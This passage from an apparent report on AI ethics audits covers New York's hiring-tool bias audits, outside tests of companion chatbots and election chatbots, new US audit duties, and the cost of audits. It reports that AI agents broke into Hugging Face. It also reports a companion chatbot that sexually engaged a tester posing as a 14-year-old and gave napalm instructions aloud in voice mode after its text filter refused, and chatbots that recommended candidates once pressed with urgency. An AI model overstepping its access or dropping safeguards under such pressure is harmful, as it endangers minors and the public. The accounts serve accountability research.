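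Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Each employer can then publish the pooled result, provided it contributed its own records if it had any. Pooling helps small employers, whose own numbers may be too low to mean much, but it can also hide a low ratio at one of them. In this invented example, a retailer and a law firm use the same tool:

| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio for women |
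|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Law firm | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

The law firm can publish an impact ratio of 0.95, even though the gap in its own data is far too large to be due to chance. Gerchick and colleagues write that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses.

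If auditors have too few real records, they may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores give ratios near 1 in any large sample, however the tool scores real candidates.

### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's reviews. RiskTemplate's guide for companies, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while DCWP had found one. The 17 violations are unproven, but a few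 borderline cases would not explain so large a difference.

According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100percentbronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The Cornell students had the same problem two years earlier. The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

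WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, says the agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine wants to regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, The Chief's October 2026 report on a city council hearing.

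In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. It is unclear whether DCWP has fined anyone since, or whether the city will amend the law. Without an amendment, DCWP would still have to prove how much weight an employer gives a tool's score before it could demand an audit.

### No documented repairs

Nobody has documented a case in which an audit under the law changed a tool. The closest evidence is that some employers stopped using or avoided the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it no longer used them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others avoided them although nobody was enforcing the law. These employers were reacting to the law, not to a bad ratio. It is unclear whether their candidates are better off, because employers don't have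 to publish ratios for screening done by people.

Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits over time, but they found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Most reports gave no version number for the tool. A ratio might have changed because the vendor fixed the software, different people applied or the auditor used other data.

Employers or vendors may have fixed biased tools privately. Some of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed also advised clients on reducing bias, and one described clients who moved from denial to acceptance as the results came in. But the law doesn't require employers to fix a biased tool. An employer that wants a fix may have to persuade the vendor, which has no duties under the law.

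### What one number is good for

The audits described earlier were much broader. ORCAA talked to groups representing minority and autistic candidates, and the Copenhagen panel asked what dispatchers were supposed to do with an alert. An auditor in New York can meet the legal minimum without speaking to any candidates, checking whether the tool picks people who can do the job, or finding out whether anyone can contest a rejection. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The ratio also doesn't compare the tool with human recruiters, so a candidate who reads that a tool scored 0.85 can't judge whether a human would be fairer.

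The law allows auditors to do more than calculate ratios. The audits described in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* also check a company's governance and risk assessment, on the grounds that a purely mathematical view of bias is insufficient. But as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains, the city's rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for more than the minimum.

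There is still a good case for requiring the number, because it takes little work to calculate. Once the records exist, the calculation takes a few divisions, while AstraZeneca's staff spent 2,000 hours on an audit that tested no software. Eticas, which audited VioGén, has built a program for the task. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, name data requirements and reliability among the remaining difficulties, so much of the work is getting usable records.

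Requiring a number also makes audits easier to compare and the rule easier to enforce. Gerchick and colleagues combined 116 audits in one dataset, which would be almost impossible with lists of tensions like the Copenhagen panel's. An inspector can check in minutes whether a website has a table of ratios and how old it is, but would struggle to prove that a company's discussion of ethics was too shallow.

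New York has so far had only part of these benefits, mainly because employers largely decide whether to publish an audit and whose data it uses. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that gives candidates a simplified score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues want a public register of audits, results at the cut-offs employers use, and a clear account of missing and pooled data. These changes would make it much harder for employers to avoid reporting the ratio or to make it look better than it is. Candidates would still need a different kind of audit to learn whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job.

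## Outside tests of chatbots and general-purpose models

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude has many uses, so an auditor must first decide which ones to examine. New York can summarize an audit of a hiring tool in a few ratios because the tool only sorts candidates. Outsiders have still begun to test chatbots through the interfaces open to any customer, as the *Gender Shades* researchers did with face software.

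### Why a chatbot is harder to audit than a risk score

An auditor who had VioGén's form and weights could calculate any score in advance, but can't predict a chatbot's every answer this way because people can type anything into it. The same chatbot can explain a tax form, comfort a teenager and tell a voter how to register, and an auditor can mark only some of these answers, such as a registration deadline, right or wrong. A reply to a teenager who feels unwanted can be good or harmful in many ways, and the harm may depend on what the chatbot wrote a week earlier.

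Answers also vary between tries, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations about self-harm. The chance that a tester holds ten such conversations and sees nothing wrong is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The tester would need 149 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that the answer may also depend on who asks, though the researchers thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

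VioGén's weights stay the same until the ministry issues a new version, but a company can change a chatbot overnight without telling its users. The same model can also behave differently depending on how people reach it. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may have added web search, standing instructions or pop-up warnings. Developers send questions through the company's API, which may lack these additions.

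Companies have raised this difference before. In 2024 journalists at Proof News used the API to test how models answered voters' questions. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google replied that their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on accuracy, and that Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach its chatbot first. Testers using the API would not have seen one of those safeguards, a pop-up (described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*) that sent users to a non-profit voting website.

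### Company, model and application

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer trains a large language model, the kind of program behind most chatbots, on a huge collection of text. The developer or another company then adapts the model for a particular use. Auditors can't tell from the model alone how people will use it, and if they look at only one product, they may miss a fault that many products share.

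The paper therefore proposes auditing the company, the model and the application, and using the results of each audit to inform the others. This table applies the idea to voting questions, using illustrative examples that are not from the paper.

| Layer | What the auditor examines | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The developer's rules, roles and procedures | Whether anyone has the job of checking voting information before an election | Whether the answers are correct |
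| Model | The trained model, before release | How often the model gives a wrong deadline without web search | What a product's search and instructions add or spoil |
| Application | A finished product | What a voter in Michigan reads on the screen | Whether the fault lies in the model or in the product around it |

The last gap matters because the right repair depends on where the error came from. Retraining the model won't help if the product's web search found an old page. But if the error comes from the model itself, every product built on it may give the same wrong date.

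The proposal by Mökander and colleagues does not cover who should carry out the audits or how to make sure that somebody acts on the results. Outsiders can do little on the first two layers without an invitation, because they can't see a company's procedures or test a model before its release. The tests of companion apps and voting answers were mainly application audits.

### Companion apps and invented teenagers

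Companion apps let people create or choose an artificial friend, mentor or romantic partner and keep up a relationship with it. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents on films, apps and other media, assessed several of them with doctors from Brainstorm, a mental-health lab at Stanford University. *AI Companions Decoded*, which it published on 30 April 2025, lists Character.AI, Nomi and Replika among the products assessed.

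For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI, testers opened accounts as invented users, including a 14-year-old and a 17-year-old. They used published research to list harms in relationships between people and AI, such as sexual misconduct, manipulation, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm, and tried to provoke each one. They then rated the product against the organization's eight principles for AI, judging the risk unacceptable on three, high on four and moderate on one.

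Character.AI's companions generally responded to obvious signs of self-harm with a hotline number or another suitable reply, and they refused many sexual prompts from the teenage accounts. But some testers found that these protections seemed to disappear in voice mode, where a companion took part in a sexual conversation with a tester who had given an age of 14. In another test, the filter stopped a companion from explaining in writing how to make napalm, but the companion explained it aloud.

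Other failures appeared only over time. One tester wrote about wanting to lose weight and got a supportive reply, but much later the companion, by then playing a boyfriend, brought the subject up dismissively. Testing with single questions would have recorded only the supportive reply.

Another question in the assessment is whether an app should encourage this kind of attachment at all. One companion questioned whether a 17-year-old really cared about it. Makers of companion apps often cite research that the apps reduce loneliness, but according to the assessment, one of the studies lasted a week and people without a companion followed a similar pattern.

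Most of the evidence is examples, which show that the failures happen and that the testers could produce them repeatedly, but not how often a real teenager would meet one. Some prompts were clearly meant to provoke, such as a request for brutal honesty and swearing. Common Sense Media also had a stake in the result, because it was supporting bills in California and New York to restrict such apps. These weaknesses matter less for the finding about age, because a single sexual conversation with a user who says they are 14 proves that the protection can fail.

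Common Sense Media recommended that nobody under 18 use companion apps and that developers stop relying on users to state their own age. It also called for scrutiny of the apps to cover manipulation and emotional dependence as well as forbidden topics, and for research on long-term effects.

*Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps*, a CNN report by Duffy, includes the companies' replies. Character.AI said it had not seen the full report and had declined to fill in a form that asked for a lot of proprietary information. It called its controls imperfect but improving, and hoped the testers had spoken to real teenage users. Nomi's chief executive agreed that children should not use the app and noted that its terms already forbade them to. Replika did not respond. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says* (2025) adds that neither Character.AI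 nor Nomi directly addressed the findings.

Character.AI was right that adults with invented accounts are a poor substitute for teenagers. But the company has records of real conversations and could have used them to report how often its filters failed. Independent testers also face "significant legal uncertainty" because of platforms' terms of service, Torney (2025) said in written answers to a US Senate committee, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*.

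### Lawsuits, regulators and the assessment

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company would limit them to two hours a day until then and introduce a new age-checking system. Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the restriction as in force from 25 November and notes that teenagers can still use the app to make videos and stories. Within seven months, the company had come close to adopting two of Common Sense Media's recommendations.

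Character.AI had stronger reasons to act than an unfavourable rating, though. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors on the day of the lawsuit, six months before the assessment. By October 2025, it faced several more lawsuits over young users and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven chatbot companies. California had just passed rules for chatbots, and two senators proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors the day before the announcement.

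In its explanation, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI cited news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from "regulators, safety experts, and parents". It did not name Common Sense Media there, although the safety experts may have included it. The company also wrote that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Common Sense Media had made much the same argument in April, when it asked people to look beyond forbidden topics. But Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, was also warning about emotional dependence, so the argument can't be credited to the assessment alone.

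The assessment may have had more influence through politicians. Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, described the tests with teenage accounts to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, six weeks before the announcement. The campaign group ParentsTogether mentions Common Sense Media's research alongside the lawsuits and its own work. Most plausibly, lawsuits and regulators forced the decision, and the assessment gave them evidence. A bad rating alone is unlikely to make a company give up about a tenth of its 20 million users, the loss SiliconANGLE expected.

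Jain objected that the new policy kept the features that foster dependence, for both adults and children. She also worried about teenagers suddenly losing a companion they had come to depend on, a harm that the assessment's main recommendation could also cause.

### Seven chatbots and a voter's questions

In the autumn of 2026, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American non-profit, published a test of chatbots' answers about the midterm elections. It had commissioned the test from Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the testers had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races by late October. They used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions, which avoids the main weakness of a test built on provocative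 prompts.

Voting rules are a good subject for testing chatbots because officials publish the correct answers. The rules are also easy to get wrong. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which assessed six models, notes that the rules vary by state and often by county, and can change from one election to the next.

In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

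| Product | Answers on voting that were wrong or outdated |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | about 1 in 3 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | about 1 in 4 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1 in 10 |
| All seven products | 13.9% |

The other four were Perplexity and three Google products: Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner gives no separate rates for them. If each of the seven supplied the same number of answers, the four averaged about

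(7 × 13.9% − 33.3% − 25% − 10%) / 4 ≈ 7%

The overall rate doesn't measure the risk that a typical voter faced, because that risk depends on which product the voter used, and some of these products have many more users than others. Gardner's summary also gives no sample size for each product, so readers can't tell how precise the individual rates are.

When the testers asked the voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

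The study was less balanced on politics. The testers asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races, but Gardner mentions no matching questions about Republicans. Without them, the test can't show whether a chatbot treats the two parties alike.

### Was it the same Claude?

McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the results for NPR the day before the election. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes one of Claude's errors. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted the answer could have lost the chance to vote.

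Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since consumer chatbots have had election safeguards that the API lacked. But Aciman said only that safeguards may have been missing, and Anthropic could have asked the same questions on its website and published the answers. IFPG's comparison was internal, so outsiders can't judge it either. Until one side publishes a comparison, the one-in-three figure is better evidence about the model developers get through the API than about the chatbot on Anthropic's website. Errors through the API still matter, because other companies build products on it.

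In either case, the result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated aims. In April, the company had written in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that people who ask Claude about politics should get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses".

Microsoft did not dispute the method. Its spokesperson, Jessica Dash, told NPR that the company had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions". In the reported statement, she did not specify what had changed, when, or whether the test had prompted the changes.

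NPR also ran a small test of five chatbots, with reporters posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, four listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative to consider, but none did so for the independent. OpenAI said the experiment sought to elicit a particular response and did not represent normal use. Anthropic said requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in a week in September. Only the companies have such figures, which measure how often people ask for voting advice but not how often the safeguard fails when they do.

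### How long a result lasts

Six days before Gardner published the October results, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that official information on deadlines and voting locations was available directly in ChatGPT. The rate of one in ten may mix answers from before and after the change, or describe a version of ChatGPT that voters could no longer use, depending on when the testers collected their sample.

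An update can also change the consumer product without changing the model. Anthropic told NPR that it had revised Claude's default instructions on its website to improve answers to requests for voting advice. A tester who used the API might see no difference after that change. Answers can become wrong even without an update. If a state moves a deadline, a chatbot that gave the right date in August is wrong in October.

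*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), led by Sarah Cen, tracked this kind of drift over a whole campaign. It found that the traits models associated with the candidates shifted over the months, which a test in a single week could not have detected. Fortune (2025) reports that models associated Donald Trump more strongly with "competent" and "trustworthy" after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as his opponent, but that the researchers did not claim the change of opponent had caused the shift.

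Published audits usually become outdated unless someone revises them. The web version of the companion assessment, Common Sense Media's *Character.AI*, still describes the app as allowing teenagers and does not mention the November 2025 limits. Its advice to parents is sound but based on an outdated description.

The remedy is to repeat the test, with enough questions to distinguish a repair from luck. Suppose testers put 100 randomly chosen voting questions to Copilot and found 25 wrong answers, then put another 100 to the updated version and found 15. The significance test used earlier for hiring software gives

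z = (0.25 − 0.15) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.77

which is below 1.96, so even a drop from 25% to 15% could be due to chance. With 200 questions each time, z would be 2.5. Testers also need to record the date, interface, settings and exact wording, or they won't know whether they have repeated the same test. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, would go further and replace occasional tests with continuous monitoring. That suits election information, where a finding published in November comes too late for anyone who missed a deadline in October.

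Harder faults can remain even after repeated tests. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but often failed to recognise other signs of mental illness in teenagers. Explicit mentions are also the easiest to test with a single message.

### What the new audit duties cover

The US government has begun to ask large AI developers for outside audits. On 3 December 2026, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, under an accord they had signed with the White House in September. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes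 a description of the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

The White House says the auditors' task is to "monitor model safety", according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and each company must also set up an internal team to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a Chinese news item, adds that the companies will publish a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

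These reported commitments don't require auditors to check for unfair treatment, emotional dependence or wrong voting deadlines. "Model safety" is vague enough to cover a companion chatbot that encourages self-harm, and January's standards could make that explicit. But the six companies don't include Character.AI or Microsoft, whose Copilot got about a quarter of the voting answers wrong.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires independent safety audits of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. It is the first law in the United States to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller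 company would be exempt regardless of how many teenagers used its app.

Each of these developers must publish a framework that sets out its safety practices. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, an outside auditor must check every year whether the developer complies with the act's requirements for that framework, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. Akerman, also a law firm, writes that the act does not on its face let Illinois decide "which models or outputs are good or bad". Auditors check whether the company follows its own stated protocols. Under the three-layer proposal, this is mainly an audit of the company.

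The Illinois audit therefore covers ethical questions only if a developer puts them in its framework. A developer that promised to protect minors from sexual conversations might have to show an auditor that it had kept the promise. But developers write the frameworks that auditors check them against, so they have a reason to promise little or to word their promises vaguely, as AstraZeneca did when it pledged to "endeavour" to use inclusive data.

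## Why ethics audits are slow and costly

Illinois and New York can require audits, but auditors still need time, money and access to do them. This table compares the individual audits described so far. New York has too many bias audits to fit in a single row.

| Audit | Time | Auditors | Hours or price | Access | Who paid or commissioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen cardiac-arrest detector | A series of workshops | Panel with more than 30 authors | Unpaid; hours not disclosed | Documents, staff, trial results | Ambulance service's researchers commissioned it |
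| AstraZeneca | 14 weeks | Not disclosed | About 2,000 staff hours; fee not disclosed | Documents, staff | AstraZeneca |
| Face-analysis products | Tests in April and May 2017 | 2, plus labellers | Not disclosed | Outputs | None of the tested companies |
| pymetrics | About 4 months | 4 | $104,465 | Code, data, staff | pymetrics |
| HireVue | About 2 months | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Documents, staff | HireVue |
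| Allegheny County risk score | Not disclosed | 2 | Not disclosed | Documents | The county |
| VioGén | 7 months | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Interviews, public records | Not the ministry |
| Character.AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Outputs | Common Sense Media |
| Chatbots' voting answers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Outputs | Innovating for the Public Good |

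Only the pymetrics audit has a published price, and it excludes the hours worked by the company's own staff. AstraZeneca's figure covers only its staff's hours, so the two can't be compared directly. An organisation planning an audit has to budget for both the fee and its staff's time.

### What auditors report

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) give a broader picture of how long audits take in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. Between April and August 2022 they interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries, after approaching 100. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and the remaining five had internal auditors. All 23 were private, and more than half were start-ups.

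The interviewees' audits typically took between a few weeks and a year or more, depending on when the client's staff were free, whether data and evidence were available, and whether the auditors needed more fieldwork. Auditors and clients often renegotiated the length, tasks and final products during the work. External auditors also hoped for further business because they combined auditing with consulting, so some of the extra weeks may have benefited them more than the audit.

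Most of the work was identifying risks and checking models, usually for bias, privacy problems or a lack of explainability. The auditors talked mainly to data scientists, technology managers, and risk and compliance staff. They sought out members of the public in only a few cases, so consulting the people affected can't explain much of the time these audits took.

Almost every audit produced a technical report, but nearly all were for the client's own use. Many auditors had no specific measure of success, and some were surprised to be asked for one. Others judged success by smaller gaps between groups, more accurate models or better governance. Without an agreed measure, a client can't tell whether a twelve-week audit was worth more than a four-week one.

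These are the auditors' own accounts, from before the release of ChatGPT, and they may not apply to audits by newspapers, universities or public bodies. But *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an earlier survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini that included such auditors, found some of the same difficulties. It received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. The auditors ranked cost and organisations not wanting an audit as the two biggest barriers.

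Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four linked to results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more. Auditors who can't read each other's work have to solve many of the same problems again, and their clients pay for the repeated work.

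More recent interviews suggest that access and time are still problems. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) said that outside auditors can access proprietary models only if the developer agrees. One said that the time an evaluation takes is often hard to measure when the work is chaotic. Some figures may therefore be missing from the table because nobody recorded them.

### Where the time goes

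The first delay comes before the audit starts, while the auditors and the organization being audited negotiate what the auditors may see and publish. In the field scan, 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors, but no first-party auditors, lacked access to data or technical parts of the system that they needed. Several interviewees said that companies avoided audits because a record of discrimination could be used against them in court.

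Companies also have legitimate reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Goyal and colleagues explain that access can expose trade secrets and personal data, and that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct parts of a model by querying it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests protections such as monitored devices for auditors or supervised work on the company's premises, each of which takes time to arrange.

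Third-party auditors can skip the negotiation but may need legal advice instead. A journalist in the field scan said the biggest barrier was probably the US computer-crime law, which might apply to people who scrape websites against the sites' terms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also finds that independent auditors have too little legal protection from lawsuits.

An outside inquiry can be quick if the company keeps it narrow. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the two sides had agreed on seven questions in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. An inquiry this limited is a poor guide to how long a full audit would take.

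Auditors often need documents that nobody wrote. Schiff and colleagues found that many companies had no list of their models and no record of why developers made particular choices. One auditor said that "no one can locate the data" or the people who had decided on the trade-offs. The auditor must then find former project members, compare what they remember and ask someone to write the missing document. Many auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to build basic records, which is useful but closer to consulting than auditing.

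Missing demographic data can delay a fairness test even longer. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications a month, 2% of them from Native American candidates, and the auditor wants at least 100 such applications to get a usable selection rate. If everyone states their ethnicity, the employer needs

100 / (500 × 0.02) = 10 months

to collect them. If only half do, it needs 20 months, and the candidates who answer may differ from those who don't. An auditor who can't wait has to leave the group out, combine several years or employers, or publish a very uncertain figure.

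A supplier can stop an audit even when the client is willing to help. The AstraZeneca employee who had tried and failed to get a supplier's training data could only refer the auditors to the supplier. They would then have had to write to another company, wait for its lawyers and possibly negotiate a second confidentiality agreement. If the client's contract includes no right to information, the auditor depends on the supplier's cooperation, even though 86% of respondents in the field scan thought that vendors and their clients should both be responsible for bias in purchased tools.

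Experts from different fields also need time to understand each other. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues about data scientists who wanted a technical discussion and did not necessarily want other teams' opinions. The auditor's main achievement on that project was getting them to explain their work in terms that managers and compliance staff could follow. Another auditor described three teams at one company that were working on the same issues without speaking to one another. An audit can bring such teams together, but the client pays for the time this takes.

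Schiff and colleagues' interviewees raised unclear standards more often than any other difficulty, in 42 of their 161 remarks about challenges. When a standard doesn't settle how to measure bias, the auditor and client must agree on a method first. Even New York's fairly precise law leaves gaps. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that it doesn't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that the law sets no data requirements, and that some published audits appear to use data from outside the city.

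A more detailed standard would save time, but auditors disagree about how much it should specify. In the field scan, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define exactly what an audit involves, and 53% preferred guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, who then ran the auditing firm Parity, feared that a vague duty to audit would attract dishonest firms, while Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA worried that a fixed definition would be too narrow. New York's experience supports both concerns, since its law required a narrow calculation and still let auditors use weak data.

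Confidentiality makes it harder to learn which methods work. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) analyses the audit reports but can't verify that the auditors did the work they describe. It notes that confidentiality agreements may prevent auditors from giving interviews.

An audit also has to be repeated when the system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, checking new releases as they happen, and monitoring a model's behaviour continuously. Repeat audits should be cheaper than the first because the contracts and documents already exist. But one auditor told Schiff and colleagues that last year's measures were often no longer suitable, and that several systems had gone out of use before anyone could audit them again.

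### Published prices and durations

Few auditors publish what they charge. Gradient Institute's *Audit / Assessment*, an undated page from an Australian provider, lists durations but no prices. Its shortest services are "snapshots", in which staff interview people and read documents for one to two weeks. A system audit takes four to six weeks and includes a detailed look at the design and performance measures.

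*How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) gives prices for a firm called Bias Audit USA. It also says that large firms commonly charge tens of thousands of dollars for complex work, but a provider that advertises low prices has an interest in describing its rivals as expensive.

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates the cost of auditing the most advanced AI developers, but calls its estimates very uncertain. They cover audits of safety and security, so an audit of fairness or emotional dependence could cost more or less. The European Commission has estimated the cost of certifying a system under the EU's AI Act, though critics consider its figure too low.

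| Service | Time or price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of a system or its governance | 1–2 weeks | Gradient Institute, provider's figure |
| System audit or governance review | 4–6 weeks | Gradient Institute, provider's figure |
| New York bias audit, one tool | $1,950 | Langley, provider's figure |
| New York bias audit, two or three tools | $3,950 | Langley, provider's figure |
| Certification under the AI Act | €16,800–23,000 on average | European Commission, estimate |
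| Frontier developer, limited assurance | $300,000–600,000 | *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate |
| Frontier developer, moderate assurance | $1 million or more | *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate |
| Frontier developer, high or very high assurance | Several million dollars a year | *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate |

The lowest cost estimate for auditing a frontier developer is more than 150 times the price of the cheapest New York audit. A New York auditor needs a table of candidates and some simple division, while a frontier developer's auditor must examine a general-purpose system with many uses. Even so, an auditor at the "limited" level relies heavily on what the company says about itself. At the more expensive levels, the money goes mainly toward evidence that the company can't select as easily, gathered over months or years.

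### Ways to spend less

A smaller team is the easiest saving. The organisers of the Copenhagen panel now recommend 10 to 20 people, after more than 40 experts had struggled to combine their findings on another system. The number of pairs who might need to resolve a disagreement grows quickly with the size of the team:

40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs

15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs

Not every pair of team members has to talk, but a team of 15 is still much easier to coordinate than a larger one. It is also more likely to lack someone who would notice a particular problem. Even the large panel in Copenhagen had no dispatchers. If a team has to be small, it should therefore include someone who uses the system or lives with its decisions, and consult other specialists as questions arise.

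A short snapshot relies on interviews and documents, so it can miss the same faults as AstraZeneca's audit. A company can sensibly use a snapshot to decide what to examine in a full audit, but it shouldn't advertise the snapshot as a full audit.

Better records would save more time than any other remedy and sacrifice the least. If developers write down where the data came from, who approved each use and how the model performed in tests, an auditor can start with those notes instead of searching for former employees. This shifts work to the developers, who must also document systems that nobody audits. Auditors still need to check some of the records against the system itself, because developers may describe what they meant to build rather than what they built. Better records also come too late for old systems whose developers have left.

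Auditors can also make their reports easier to reuse. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every fairness report should contain, including the number of people whose group is unknown. None requires demographic data that the organisation doesn't already hold. Reporting these items saves the next auditor from having to work out how large the gaps in the data were, although it doesn't fill them.

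Software can sometimes help when data on traits such as ethnicity is missing. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used a program that searches for groups with unusual results without needing those labels. This avoids a long data collection, but someone still has to work out who the people in a flagged group are and whether the system treated them unfairly.

Auditors already have plenty of tools to share. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) catalogued 390 of them and drew on interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations about where their tools fell short. In the field scan, 38% of auditors used none of the ready-made tools the researchers asked about. One reason, according to Reid Blackman, who runs the consultancy Virtue, is that software can calculate several measures of fairness, but people have to decide which one suits the case. Shared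 tools can save auditors from rewriting the same code, as long as nobody treats the default setting as an ethical decision.

Automated testing suits systems that change often, because a test, once written, costs little to repeat after each update. Mökander reviews proposals for continuous auditing, in which software checks a system against relevant standards almost in real time. But the software checks only what somebody thought to measure. A test could count how often the Copenhagen software missed a cardiac arrest without addressing what dispatchers should do with an alert. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that the savings may disappear if auditors spend them on more computing.

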